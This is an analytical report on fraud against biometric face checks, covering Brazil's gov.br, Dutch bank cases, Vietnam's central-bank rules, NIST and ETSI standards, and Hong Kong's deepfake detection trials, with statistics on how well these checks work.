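An account on gov.br has one of three levels: bronze, silver or gold. Serpro, the government technology company that runs the platform, says a gold account gives access to all 4,500 of the platform's digital services, including Meu INSS, the app for pensions and other benefits. Someone who takes over one gold account can therefore reach many services.

Serpro also supplies face checks to government services. According to Serpro, its matcher compares a selfie with a stored photo and returns a similarity percentage, and its passive liveness check is meant to detect photos, videos, masks and deepfakes. Since 2021, gov.br has also offered two-factor login. Serpro's *Portal gov.br oferece camada extra de segurança* recommends it to the service's more than 100 million users, but presents it as one of several ways to log in.

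On 13 May 2025 the Brazilian Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group that had simulated other people's faces to take control of their gov.br accounts. Police had five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, according to the security company Brownpipe. In *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, an opinion article in a national newspaper, Souza Júnior (2025) puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists the methods as deepfakes, simulated videos and highly realistic masks.

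That list nearly matches the one Serpro gave for its liveness check, so the group did not need a kind of fake the designers had overlooked. A mask is a presentation attack, but an attacker can show a deepfake on a screen or inject it. Without a count for each method, it is impossible to tell whether better PAD or better capture integrity would have stopped more of the 3,000.

Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reports that the group collected payments meant for the real beneficiaries and obtained payroll loans in their names through Meu INSS. Repayments on these loans come straight out of the beneficiary's pension or benefit. The total loss, the results of any prosecutions and the clue that first led police to the group are unclear. The gov.br case is therefore much weaker evidence than the Dutch one about what catches this kind of fraud.

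### Opening, logging in and recovering

A face check can use more information when the service already knows the customer. The table compares opening an account, logging in, and recovering an account after losing a password or phone.

| | Opening an account | Logging in | Recovering an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture used for comparison | Portrait on a document the applicant supplies | Picture the service already holds | Picture the service already holds |
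| Device history | None | Usually available | Often no use, because the user may have a new phone |
| Person who could notice the fraud | Someone who has no account and gets no messages from the service | The account holder | The account holder |

At account opening, the impostor supplies both pictures. He can choose whose document to use, and if he can forge documents, he can alter the portrait as well as the selfie. The matcher also has to accept a portrait that is small and may be old, which leaves more room for an altered face. On gov.br, the attacker has to match a photo the government already holds. This should be harder, although attackers still succeeded with 3,000 accounts, and matching the stored photo does not show that the new image is live.

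People may take a long time to find out that someone has opened an account in their name. In a case before the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2024), someone opened a bank account in a consumer's name in March 2019, and the consumer reported the identity fraud to the police 22 months later, in January 2021. A person who can no longer log in to an account they use has a reason to complain at once.

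Account recovery loses much of this advantage. Particle.news' *Brazil Issues Guidance as Phishing Scams Target Gov.br Digital IDs* summarizes the Brazilian management ministry's advice to people who have lost access. An account recovered with the owner's face keeps its level, while one recovered by phone number or email address drops to bronze. The ministry thus treats the face as the strongest proof of identity, which makes sense against criminals who steal phone numbers. But anyone with a fake face that passes the check would receive a gold account and all its services without knowing the password. Whether the Face Off group used this route is unknown.

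### Finding the fraud after the face check

A face check assesses each application or login separately. Other safeguards look for links between applications or logins, which can limit how long a successful fraud method keeps working.

Suppose each fraudulent account has a probability $d$ of being noticed, independently of the others, and that the bank then finds and closes all the linked accounts. The average number of accounts opened before the first one is noticed is

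$$\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

At $d$ = 2% the formula gives 49 accounts, about what happened at ABN AMRO, and at $d$ = 10% it gives nine. One case is too little to estimate $d$ well, since 47 accounts would be compatible with anything from about 0.05% to 7.5%. But under this formula, a modest check after the face match that raised $d$ from 2% to 10% could cut the damage by about 80%, even if the same false faces kept passing.

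The selfies themselves might have linked the ABN AMRO applications, since they all started from one man's face and some may have resembled each other. A bank could compare each new selfie with those of earlier applicants, and Serpro already offers this kind of one-to-many search. But with $N$ earlier selfies and a false match rate of $f$, the bank should expect $Nf$ false links for each honest applicant. At the rate of one in 10,000 used in the Homeland Security matching tests, a search through 10,000 recent selfies would produce an average of one false link per applicant. At one in a million, it would produce one for every hundred applicants, which staff could review, but the stricter threshold would also miss more of the altered faces.

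A bank could also limit the number of accounts per phone. With a limit of two, 47 accounts would require 24 phones, or some way of disguising the phones. A limit of one would cost less to get around than it sounds and would hurt couples who share a phone. In the Kifid case, the bank's monitoring system detected and blocked an attempt to link a new phone to the account.

By then, a month had passed. Four days after opening the account, the fraudster had used it to open another at Rabobank, which accepted a payment of €0.01 from the first account as proof of identity. The fraudster had then used the Rabobank account to take out phone contracts in the victim's name. When ABN AMRO introduced smartphone sign-up, it also asked for a €0.01 transfer, along with an identity document and a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. It is unclear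 whether the bank still required the transfer in 2025. A fraudster who already has an account in the victim's name at any bank can always pass this check, so it does not independently confirm identity.

Dutch banks must also keep monitoring customers after accepting them and report unusual transactions, according to the Dutch central bank, DNB. Monitoring might flag an account that starts receiving large sums from strangers, but only after someone has sent the money, so it limits losses more than it prevents them. The guidance for gov.br users likewise recommends checking recent logins and blocking unknown devices after they regain control of an account.

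### What the organizations changed

ABN AMRO has said little publicly about its response. Its *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 people, warns about careless handling of personal documents and reports that 47% of young adults keep a copy of their identity document online, against 35% of people aged 35 and over. This is relevant to how the fraudster got his documents, but the bank announced no change to the selfie check there. It may have made one without announcing it. Another bank, ING, described its own measures only as "visible and invisible" in Rietkerk's *Alarm om nieuwe criminele truc met deepfake* (2024), a report on criminals who steal customers' faces.

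Brazil has since relied more on biometrics. *Portaria Conjunta MGI/MDS/MPS nº 76, de 19 de novembro de 2025* (Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos, 2025), a joint order of three ministries, makes biometric registration compulsory for people who receive federal social security benefits, with exemptions where the state has not made registration possible. By 2026, beneficiaries also had to pass a face check against the electoral court's database before unlocking their benefit for a payroll loan, the type of loan the Face Off group had taken out. Neither rule is known to be a response to that case.

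A larger and better set of official photos improves matching, but it does not help the service distinguish a live face from a mask or a deepfake. Relying on those photos also excludes people who are not in the database. Brazil's federal prosecutors, MPF (2026), took up complaints from migrants who could not unlock their benefits because the service accepted only the electoral database. Most foreign residents cannot register to vote, so no threshold would let them through. Like the Windows Hello users with external cameras, they would not appear in a BPCER.

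Neither organization appears to have published counts of face fraud from before and after its case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes reduced the fraud.

### What incident counts leave out

The 47 accounts are not enough to judge ABN AMRO's checks without knowing how many applications the man made. The checks stopped 6% of his applications if he made 50, and 99% if he made 4,700. Police and prosecutors usually count either successes or attempts, depending on the evidence they have.

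Brazilian police have handled other cases of the second kind. In October 2024 the Federal District's civil police broke up a group that had made more than 550 attempts on digital bank accounts, according to Jornal Empresas e Negócios. O Popular reports a separate operation in Goiânia and São Paulo against suspects accused of trying to fool the face check for 259 accounts at a digital bank. Brightside gives both numbers for a Hong Kong case from April 2025.

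| Case | Known attempts | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | Not published | 47 accounts opened |
| gov.br, Operation Face Off | Not published | About 3,000 accounts accessed |
| Federal District, digital banks | More than 550 | Unclear |
| Goiânia and São Paulo, digital bank | 259 accounts | Unclear |
| Hong Kong | 44 applications | About 30 |

In Hong Kong, 68% of the applications succeeded, but that figure comes from one group that police caught, so it does not carry over to other attackers. Groups that fail on their first few tries rarely become police cases, so success rates in known cases are skewed upwards.

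Serpro's published figures do not show how often its face matcher accepts impostors. Serpro reports about 400,000 comparisons a day, or 146 million a year. The 3,000 gov.br accounts equal about one in 49,000 of those, but this ratio is not a miss rate, because almost all the comparisons involve genuine users and many come from other services. Serpro also reports 99.9% accuracy. If one comparison in 1,000 involved an impostor, a matcher that accepted everybody would be just as accurate. Separate error rates for impostors and genuine users would be more useful, but in 2021 the campaign group Coding Rights alleged that Serpro had refused to release error rates for its matcher, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says there’s no transparency in face biometrics use*.

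Fraud counts leave out undetected cases. The Amsterdam man was caught after pairing a man's face with a woman's document, and someone who avoided that mistake might still be opening accounts. A bank with two separate ways of finding frauds can estimate how many it has missed. Suppose victims' complaints reveal 40 false accounts and shared devices reveal 30, with 12 on both lists. The device check found 12 of the 40 accounts that victims reported, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all false accounts, there are 30 / 0.3 = 100 in total. The two methods together found 58, so the bank has missed 42. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same careless fraudsters, and it leaves out any fraud that neither method could find.

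Totals from police and vendors have other weaknesses. Police totals depend on how many victims come forward. Vendors see blocked attempts, which police seldom do, but each uses its own definition of an attempt. If one attacker's software retries a login 100 times, a vendor may record one attack or 100. Brightside cautions that most of these figures come from companies that sell deepfake detection, and that the companies' methods are not comparable. The 783% rise in injection attacks that iProov reported for 2024 could reflect more attackers, more retries by the same attackers, more customers using its software, or better detection.

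## Vietnam's bank rules compared with American and European requirements

Vietnam, unlike ABN AMRO or gov.br, has published fraud counts from before and after a change in its checks. Its central bank made face checks compulsory for larger transfers on 1 July 2024 and collected fraud reports from the banks. Reported frauds fell by about half within two months, but the banks were also removing false accounts at the time, so the face checks probably explain only part of the fall. The central bank later added rules on liveness detection and tampered phones.

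### Face checks on larger transfers

The first rule was the State Bank of Vietnam's *Decision 2345/QD-NHNN*, signed on 18 December 2023. It sorts online payments into four types and sets a minimum check for each. For individual customers, type A needs only the password or PIN. Type B needs a check such as a one-time code, or a fingerprint or face match on the customer's own phone. For type C, the bank must compare the customer's biometric data with a reference traceable to the state. Type D adds another proof, such as a signature made with a device key.

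The reference can come from the chip in the customer's identity card, the national electronic identity account, or the bank's own database if the bank has checked it against one of the other two. This closes a gap that the Amsterdam fraudster exploited by supplying both the selfie and the portrait. An impostor in Vietnam would have to forge a police-issued chip or get a false face past both the matcher and the liveness check.

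The face check applies to transfers of more than VND 10 million (about $400), and to any transfer that takes the day's total above VND 20 million, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Adding one more protective shield to better protect customers using banking services*. Read literally, this rule lets someone who controls an account send two transfers of exactly VND 10 million a day without a face check. However, the first payment from a new phone needs a face match whatever the amount, so a thief has to pass the check once or use the victim's phone.

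Most payments fall below the threshold. On 5 July 2024, about 8.2% of transactions needed a face check, and the rest used one-time codes as before.

### Liveness standards and tampered phones

The State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 50/2024/TT-NHNN*, issued on 31 October 2024, requires a bank's face matcher to reject fewer than 5% of genuine users and accept fewer than 0.01% of impostors, measured on at least 10,000 samples. The bank must also have presentation attack detection (PAD) against "images, videos, and 3D masks", certified by a laboratory that the FIDO Alliance recognizes.

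After a run of failures, the bank must lock the face check until it has verified the customer another way. Each bank chooses how many failed tries to allow, up to ten. Ten is generous, since a false face that passes 7% of the time, FIDO's limit for remote checks, has a 52% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

A good matching result is not evidence that a system resists false faces. iBeta's *VNPay Performance Confirmation Letter* (2025) reports a test for a Vietnamese payment company in which 246 people each logged in five times and the laboratory compared each person's images with everyone else's. None of the roughly 301,000 impostor comparisons (246 × 5 × 245) succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the false acceptance rate is therefore at most 0.001%, a tenth of the circular's limit. But iBeta did no PAD testing, and its testers did not deliberately try to break in.

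The State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 77/2025/TT-NHNN* (2025) tightened the rules on 31 December 2025. The bank's press release, *Thông cáo báo chí* (2025), cites shell-company accounts, deepfakes and malware as the reasons. PAD must now meet "ISO 30107 Level 2 or an equivalent level". This requirement is less specific than it looks, because the ISO standard covers testing and reporting but defines no levels to pass. Testing laboratories introduced Levels 1 and 2, with more expensive and elaborate fakes used at Level 2, so the meaning of a certificate depends partly on who issued it.

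The start date is also unclear. Circular 77 took effect on 1 March 2026, except for two articles with later dates, neither of which is the one on PAD. But the State Bank of Vietnam (2026) gives 1 July 2026 for the Level 2 requirement. The July date probably comes from Circular 50, whose provisions took effect in stages, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Circular 50 Strengthens Security for Online Banking in Vietnam* (2025) explains.

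The other main change concerns capture integrity, and it has applied since 1 March 2026. A mobile banking app must close or suspend itself, and tell the customer why, if it detects any of the following:

- a debugger, an emulated phone, or the mode that lets a computer control an Android phone directly;
- outside code running inside the app, or an altered copy of the app;
- a phone whose owner, or someone else, has removed the manufacturer's restrictions.

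Under these conditions, an attacker could replace the camera's signal. Google advises a graded response to such signs, whereas Vietnam prescribes the same response to all of them.

The rule has two gaps. First, it does not require attestation, so a bank could comply with an app that does its own inspection of the phone, which an attacker who controls the phone can try to falsify. Second, it covers only mobile apps. For web banking, Circular 77 requires protection against a widely used list of the ten most common web vulnerabilities, which does not cover virtual cameras. Neither circular requires a laboratory test of injection-attack detection, although the central bank says that banks must periodically test their systems with simulated deepfake attacks.

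### Fraud before and after July 2024

The earliest figures appear in Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Giảm 50% số vụ việc khách hàng bị lừa đảo mất tiền* (2024), which repeats what banks reported to the central bank. In August 2024, about 700 customers lost money to fraud, roughly 50% below the monthly average for January to July. About 678 accounts received stolen money, down 72%. These percentages imply earlier averages of about 1,400 cases and 2,400 accounts a month.

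The comparison counts July in the "before" period although the rule was already in force, but this matters little. If July had seen as few cases as August, the average for January to June would have been about 1,520, and the fall would have been 54%. Relying on August alone is a greater weakness, since banks may have learned of some of that month's frauds later.

A year on, the Vietnam News Agency (2025) reported that fraud cases involving individuals were 59% below their level before July 2024 and that the number of accounts receiving illicit money was down 52%. If the two baselines are comparable, fraud cases had kept falling, but the number of receiving accounts had risen from 28% to 48% of its old level.

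Police figures for losses also fell. Lao Động's *The Ministry of Public Security points out the 7 most common forms* (2025) gives more than 6,000 detected cases and losses above VND 12 trillion for 2024, while SGGP's *Online scams inflict losses exceeding VND6 trillion in Vietnam in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 losses at over VND 6 trillion. The SGGP article also cites a National Cybersecurity Association survey of 60,300 people, which found markedly fewer victims in 2025 than in 2024.

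The amount of fraud is much less certain than the direction of the trend. Vu Ngoc Son, the association's head of technology, told VietNamNet (2025) that scams cost VND 18.9 trillion in 2024, over 50% more than the police figure. At an average of 1,400 cases a month, banks would have recorded about 9,800 in the first seven months of 2024, more than the police detected all year. The bank and police counts evidently cover different things, so neither can be used to check the size of the fall in the other.

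### What else could explain the fall

In many scams the victims make the payment themselves. On a page of the State Bank of Vietnam, a deputy minister of public security described organized groups in neighbouring countries that use deepfakes to pose as relatives or officials in calls and to promote false investments. A victim who believes such a caller will pass the face check because they are the real account holder. Checking the payer can stop only frauds in which someone else operates the account, so if these made up, for example, 30% of cases, it could prevent at most 30%. Vietnam has not published the actual share.

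Face checks could still work against scams when criminals try to move the stolen money on. VietNamNet's *Biometric security in banking* (2024) reports Son's argument that criminals who rent or buy someone else's account cannot transfer large sums out of it without the owner's face, so the money stays there. This is consistent with the number of receiving accounts falling more sharply than the number of cases. The safeguard fails if the owner agrees to do the face check, or if the criminals use enough accounts to keep every transfer small.

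Cleaning up accounts would produce the same pattern. The face rule itself exposed accounts opened with false papers, because customers had to match their identity card and face with state records to make larger transfers. From 1 January 2025, Circular 17 also barred individuals from making any online payment until they had done this. By September 2025 the central bank had cleaned 154 million accounts, flagged nearly 300,000 customers and blocked transactions worth VND 1.5 trillion, according to BizHub's *Central bank cleans 154 million accounts, blocks US$56.9 million in suspicious transactions* (2025).

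Police saw signs that the new controls hurt criminals. Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Significant drop in fraud cases* (2024) reports that a police colonel, Hoang Ngoc Bach, said fraudsters had begun to set up shell companies and direct victims to business accounts. They would have had little reason to move if personal accounts had remained as useful. But neither control covered business accounts at the time, so the move doesn't show which one caused it. Decision 2345 let companies approve large payments without a face check, and Circular 17 did not apply to them until July 2025. Circular 77 has since required a face match or a secure electronic signature from new business customers for transfers above VND 50 million, or VND 100 million in a day.

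Warnings about suspect payees are another possible explanation for the later figures. By 29 June 2026 the central bank's SIMO system had issued about 4.6 million warnings. Customers paused or cancelled more than 1.5 million transfers, worth VND 5.2 trillion, after seeing one. These transfers averaged about VND 3.5 million, well under the face-check threshold, so many would not have required a face check. The total also includes an unknown number of harmless payments that customers abandoned out of caution.

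### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The rules gave later deadlines to banks under "special control", meaning troubled banks that the central bank supervises closely. This difference created a natural experiment that nobody seems to have used. The table shows what the rules required for individual customers.

| Period | Ordinary banks | Banks under special control |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Neither rule | Neither rule |
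| July to December 2024 | Face checks on larger transfers | Neither rule |
| January to June 2025 | Face checks and compulsory matching of accounts | Face checks only |
| From July 2025 | Both rules | Both rules |

Police action and public warnings affected all banks alike. If face checks had the larger effect, ordinary banks and those under special control should have differed most in the second half of 2024 and converged in January 2025. If the account clean-up had the larger effect, a gap should have remained until July 2025. The test would be rough, because few banks were under special control, ordinary banks began cleaning up accounts well before the deadline, and criminals may have moved to the banks with weaker rules.

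A second comparison is between frauds just below and just above the VND 10 million threshold, which everything except the face check should affect about equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly frauds fell from 400 to 120 above the threshold and from 1,000 to 580 below it. The total would halve, as it did in August 2024. Frauds below the threshold fell by 42%, so without face checks those above it would have fallen to 400 × 0.58 = 232. The checks would then have prevented 232 − 120 = 112 cases, only 16% of the total fall of 700.

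Criminals who split one large transfer into several small ones would distort this estimate by moving cases from one group to the other. Sorting cases by the total each victim lost would reduce this problem. The face check on new phones applies to both groups, so the comparison would not measure its effect. The central bank could run the analysis, since banks already report frauds to it and must log the value of each transaction and the check used. The central bank would also need to record separately whether the victim or someone else made the payment.

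### American and European requirements

The closest American text is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), published in 2025. The guidelines bind federal agencies, and private banks can adopt them voluntarily. Separate volumes cover enrolment and login. For remote enrolment with a face, NIST requires PAD tested under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and sets a ceiling on IAPAR. Providers must also use technical controls, such as virtual camera detection, to increase confidence that the images come from a genuine sensor, and must analyse submitted images and video for signs of forgery. NIST sets no pass mark for these two measures.

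At login, NIST accepts a face only together with a physical authenticator such as a phone or security key. Decision 2345 only encouraged banks to add a one-time code to the face check for type-C payments, although the check on new phones gives some of the same protection. Circular 50 lists NIST's login volume as one possible basis for presentation attack detection (PAD), but the 2017 edition then in force only recommended PAD, with a target of stopping at least 90% of attacks of each type.

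Europe's equivalent for enrolment is TS 119 461, a specification from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566 refers to it for checking the identity of people who receive qualified certificates, which they use for legally binding electronic signatures. A provider that follows the specification is presumed to comply with the law, and one that uses another method must show that the method is adequate. The 2025 edition covers PAD and injection attacks, and uses CEN/TS 18099 for the injection test.

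| | Vietnam: Circulars 50 and 77 | United States: SP 800-63-4 | European Union: ETSI TS 119 461 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Banks and payment services | Federal agencies | Issuers of qualified certificates, unless they show an adequate alternative |
| When the face check happens | Larger transfers, first use, new phone | Mainly enrolment | Enrolment |
| PAD | Compulsory, with a Level 2 certificate | Compulsory for remote face comparison, with an ISO test and a limit on IAPAR | Compulsory, with an ISO test |
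| Protection against injection | App must stop on a tampered phone; no dedicated laboratory test | Checks on the sensor and for forged media; no pass mark | Compulsory, with a CEN test |
| Left to the provider | How the app detects tampering; the number of tries, up to ten; camera checks on the web | Which controls to use and how well they must work | Which products to use, and whether to use a face at all |

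Vietnam has the strictest rules about the phone, and Europe has the strictest rules about testing for injection. None of the three requires measuring how many impostors get past all the checks combined. For payments, EU law requires two independent factors out of something the customer knows, has or is, so a bank can comply without a face check, for example with a PIN and a registered phone.

### Hong Kong's deepfake trials

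The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has taken a more tentative approach and lets banks try out deepfake detectors under supervision in its "GenA.I. Sandbox". The second group of banks was due to start trials in early 2026 (HKMA, 2025). *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) covers the two deepfake detection trials that followed, at Ping An Digital Bank and HSBC.

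Ping An Digital Bank (2026) tested a system, developed with the technology company OneConnect, that checks customers' selfies in real time for forged or manipulated faces. The bank reported a "detection accuracy of over 96%" but did not give separate rates for missed deepfakes and wrongly flagged customers. 信報財經新聞's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* gives no figures for HSBC's trial.

Accuracy is the share of all test images that the detector classified correctly. If a share $\pi$ of them are deepfakes,

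$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,(1-\text{APCER}) + (1-\pi)\,(1-\text{BPCER}).$$

One equation cannot determine two error rates, even if $\pi$ is known. The next table shows how three invented detectors, each scoring 96% on a test set with equal numbers of deepfakes and genuine selfies, would perform on 100,000 selfies of which 100 are deepfakes.

| Deepfakes missed | Genuine users flagged | Deepfakes accepted, out of 100 | Customers flagged, out of 99,900 |
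|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% | 4% | 4 | 3,996 |
| 0% | 8% | 0 | 7,992 |

A bank could use the first detector to block selfies automatically, but with the third it would need staff to review selfies from thousands of honest customers. As with Serpro's accuracy figure, the score also depends on the share of deepfakes in the test set. If only 4% of the images were deepfakes, a detector that never flagged anything would score 96%.

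Fintech News Hong Kong had earlier reported that OneConnect's system had a 99% success rate against deepfakes. The drop to 96% doesn't show that the system got worse, because the first figure may cover only attacks while the second may include genuine users. The sandbox may also have used harder fakes.

### Cost, exclusion and stored faces

Vietstock's *Lenders stress importance of biometric measures* (2024) describes the technical problems banks first had with Vietnam's layered checks and the substantial resources the checks required. Nearly a month after the checks began, BizHub's *An upheaval called biometric authentication* reported that problems with the method and new forms of fraud were still causing concern. The central bank responded that congestion had affected only a few banks on the first day and that payment volumes had not fallen.

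Many customers could have had trouble even though volumes stayed steady. Of about 25 million transactions a day in July and August 2024, about 1.6 million were above VND 10 million. A matcher just under the later 5% limit would wrongly reject nearly 80,000 of those a day on the first try. Many of these customers would succeed on the second try, so their payments would still be counted in the total. Circular 50 also sets no separate limit on how many genuine users the PAD check may reject.

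Customers can be excluded as early as enrolment, when the chip in their identity card has to be read. Most could do this with a phone that has near-field communication (NFC), and a minority went to a branch for help, according to Vietstock. Older and cheaper phones often lack NFC. Báo Hải Dương (2024) identified four situations in which customers had to visit a counter to transfer VND 10 million or more. The central bank's rules reduce these difficulties. Smaller transfers do not require a face check, a bank can keep a verified reference so that customers need not read the chip each time, and a bank may offer people with disabilities another form of authentication if it confirms their consent.

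The tampering rule can shut out people who pose no threat, such as software developers and owners who have modified their phones. The Saigon Times reports that experts advise switching off developer options, undoing any modifications and not sharing the screen while banking. Some owners, however, modify an old phone because its maker no longer updates it, and they may have to choose between newer software and their bank's app.

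NIST addresses the exclusion problem by defining a non-biometric route at its middle assurance level. ETSI's specification also covers enrolment in person or through an existing electronic identity. Attackers could target any of these alternatives, so each needs checks of comparable strength.

Vietnam's rules also create large stores of face data. Circular 50 requires each bank to keep the biometric data from at least each customer's ten most recent face-checked transactions. Some Vietnamese banks had enrolled 2.6 million customers by July 2024, and a bank of that size could hold 26 million records. The data can help investigators settle a disputed payment or link frauds by the same person, but a thief could use them to make fake faces, and customers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

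The State Bank of Vietnam requires banks to limit and log access to their databases, encrypt data in transit and keep customer information out of the internet-facing parts of their networks. Viet Nam News' *Biometric surge powers digital banking overhaul* (January 2026) still argued that public trust and data security had to keep pace with the spread of biometrics. NIST goes further for logins and prefers biometric comparison on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system can affect many more people. A Vietnamese bank could not rely on that design alone for type-C payments under Decision 2345, because the bank itself had to match the face against a reference verified with the state.
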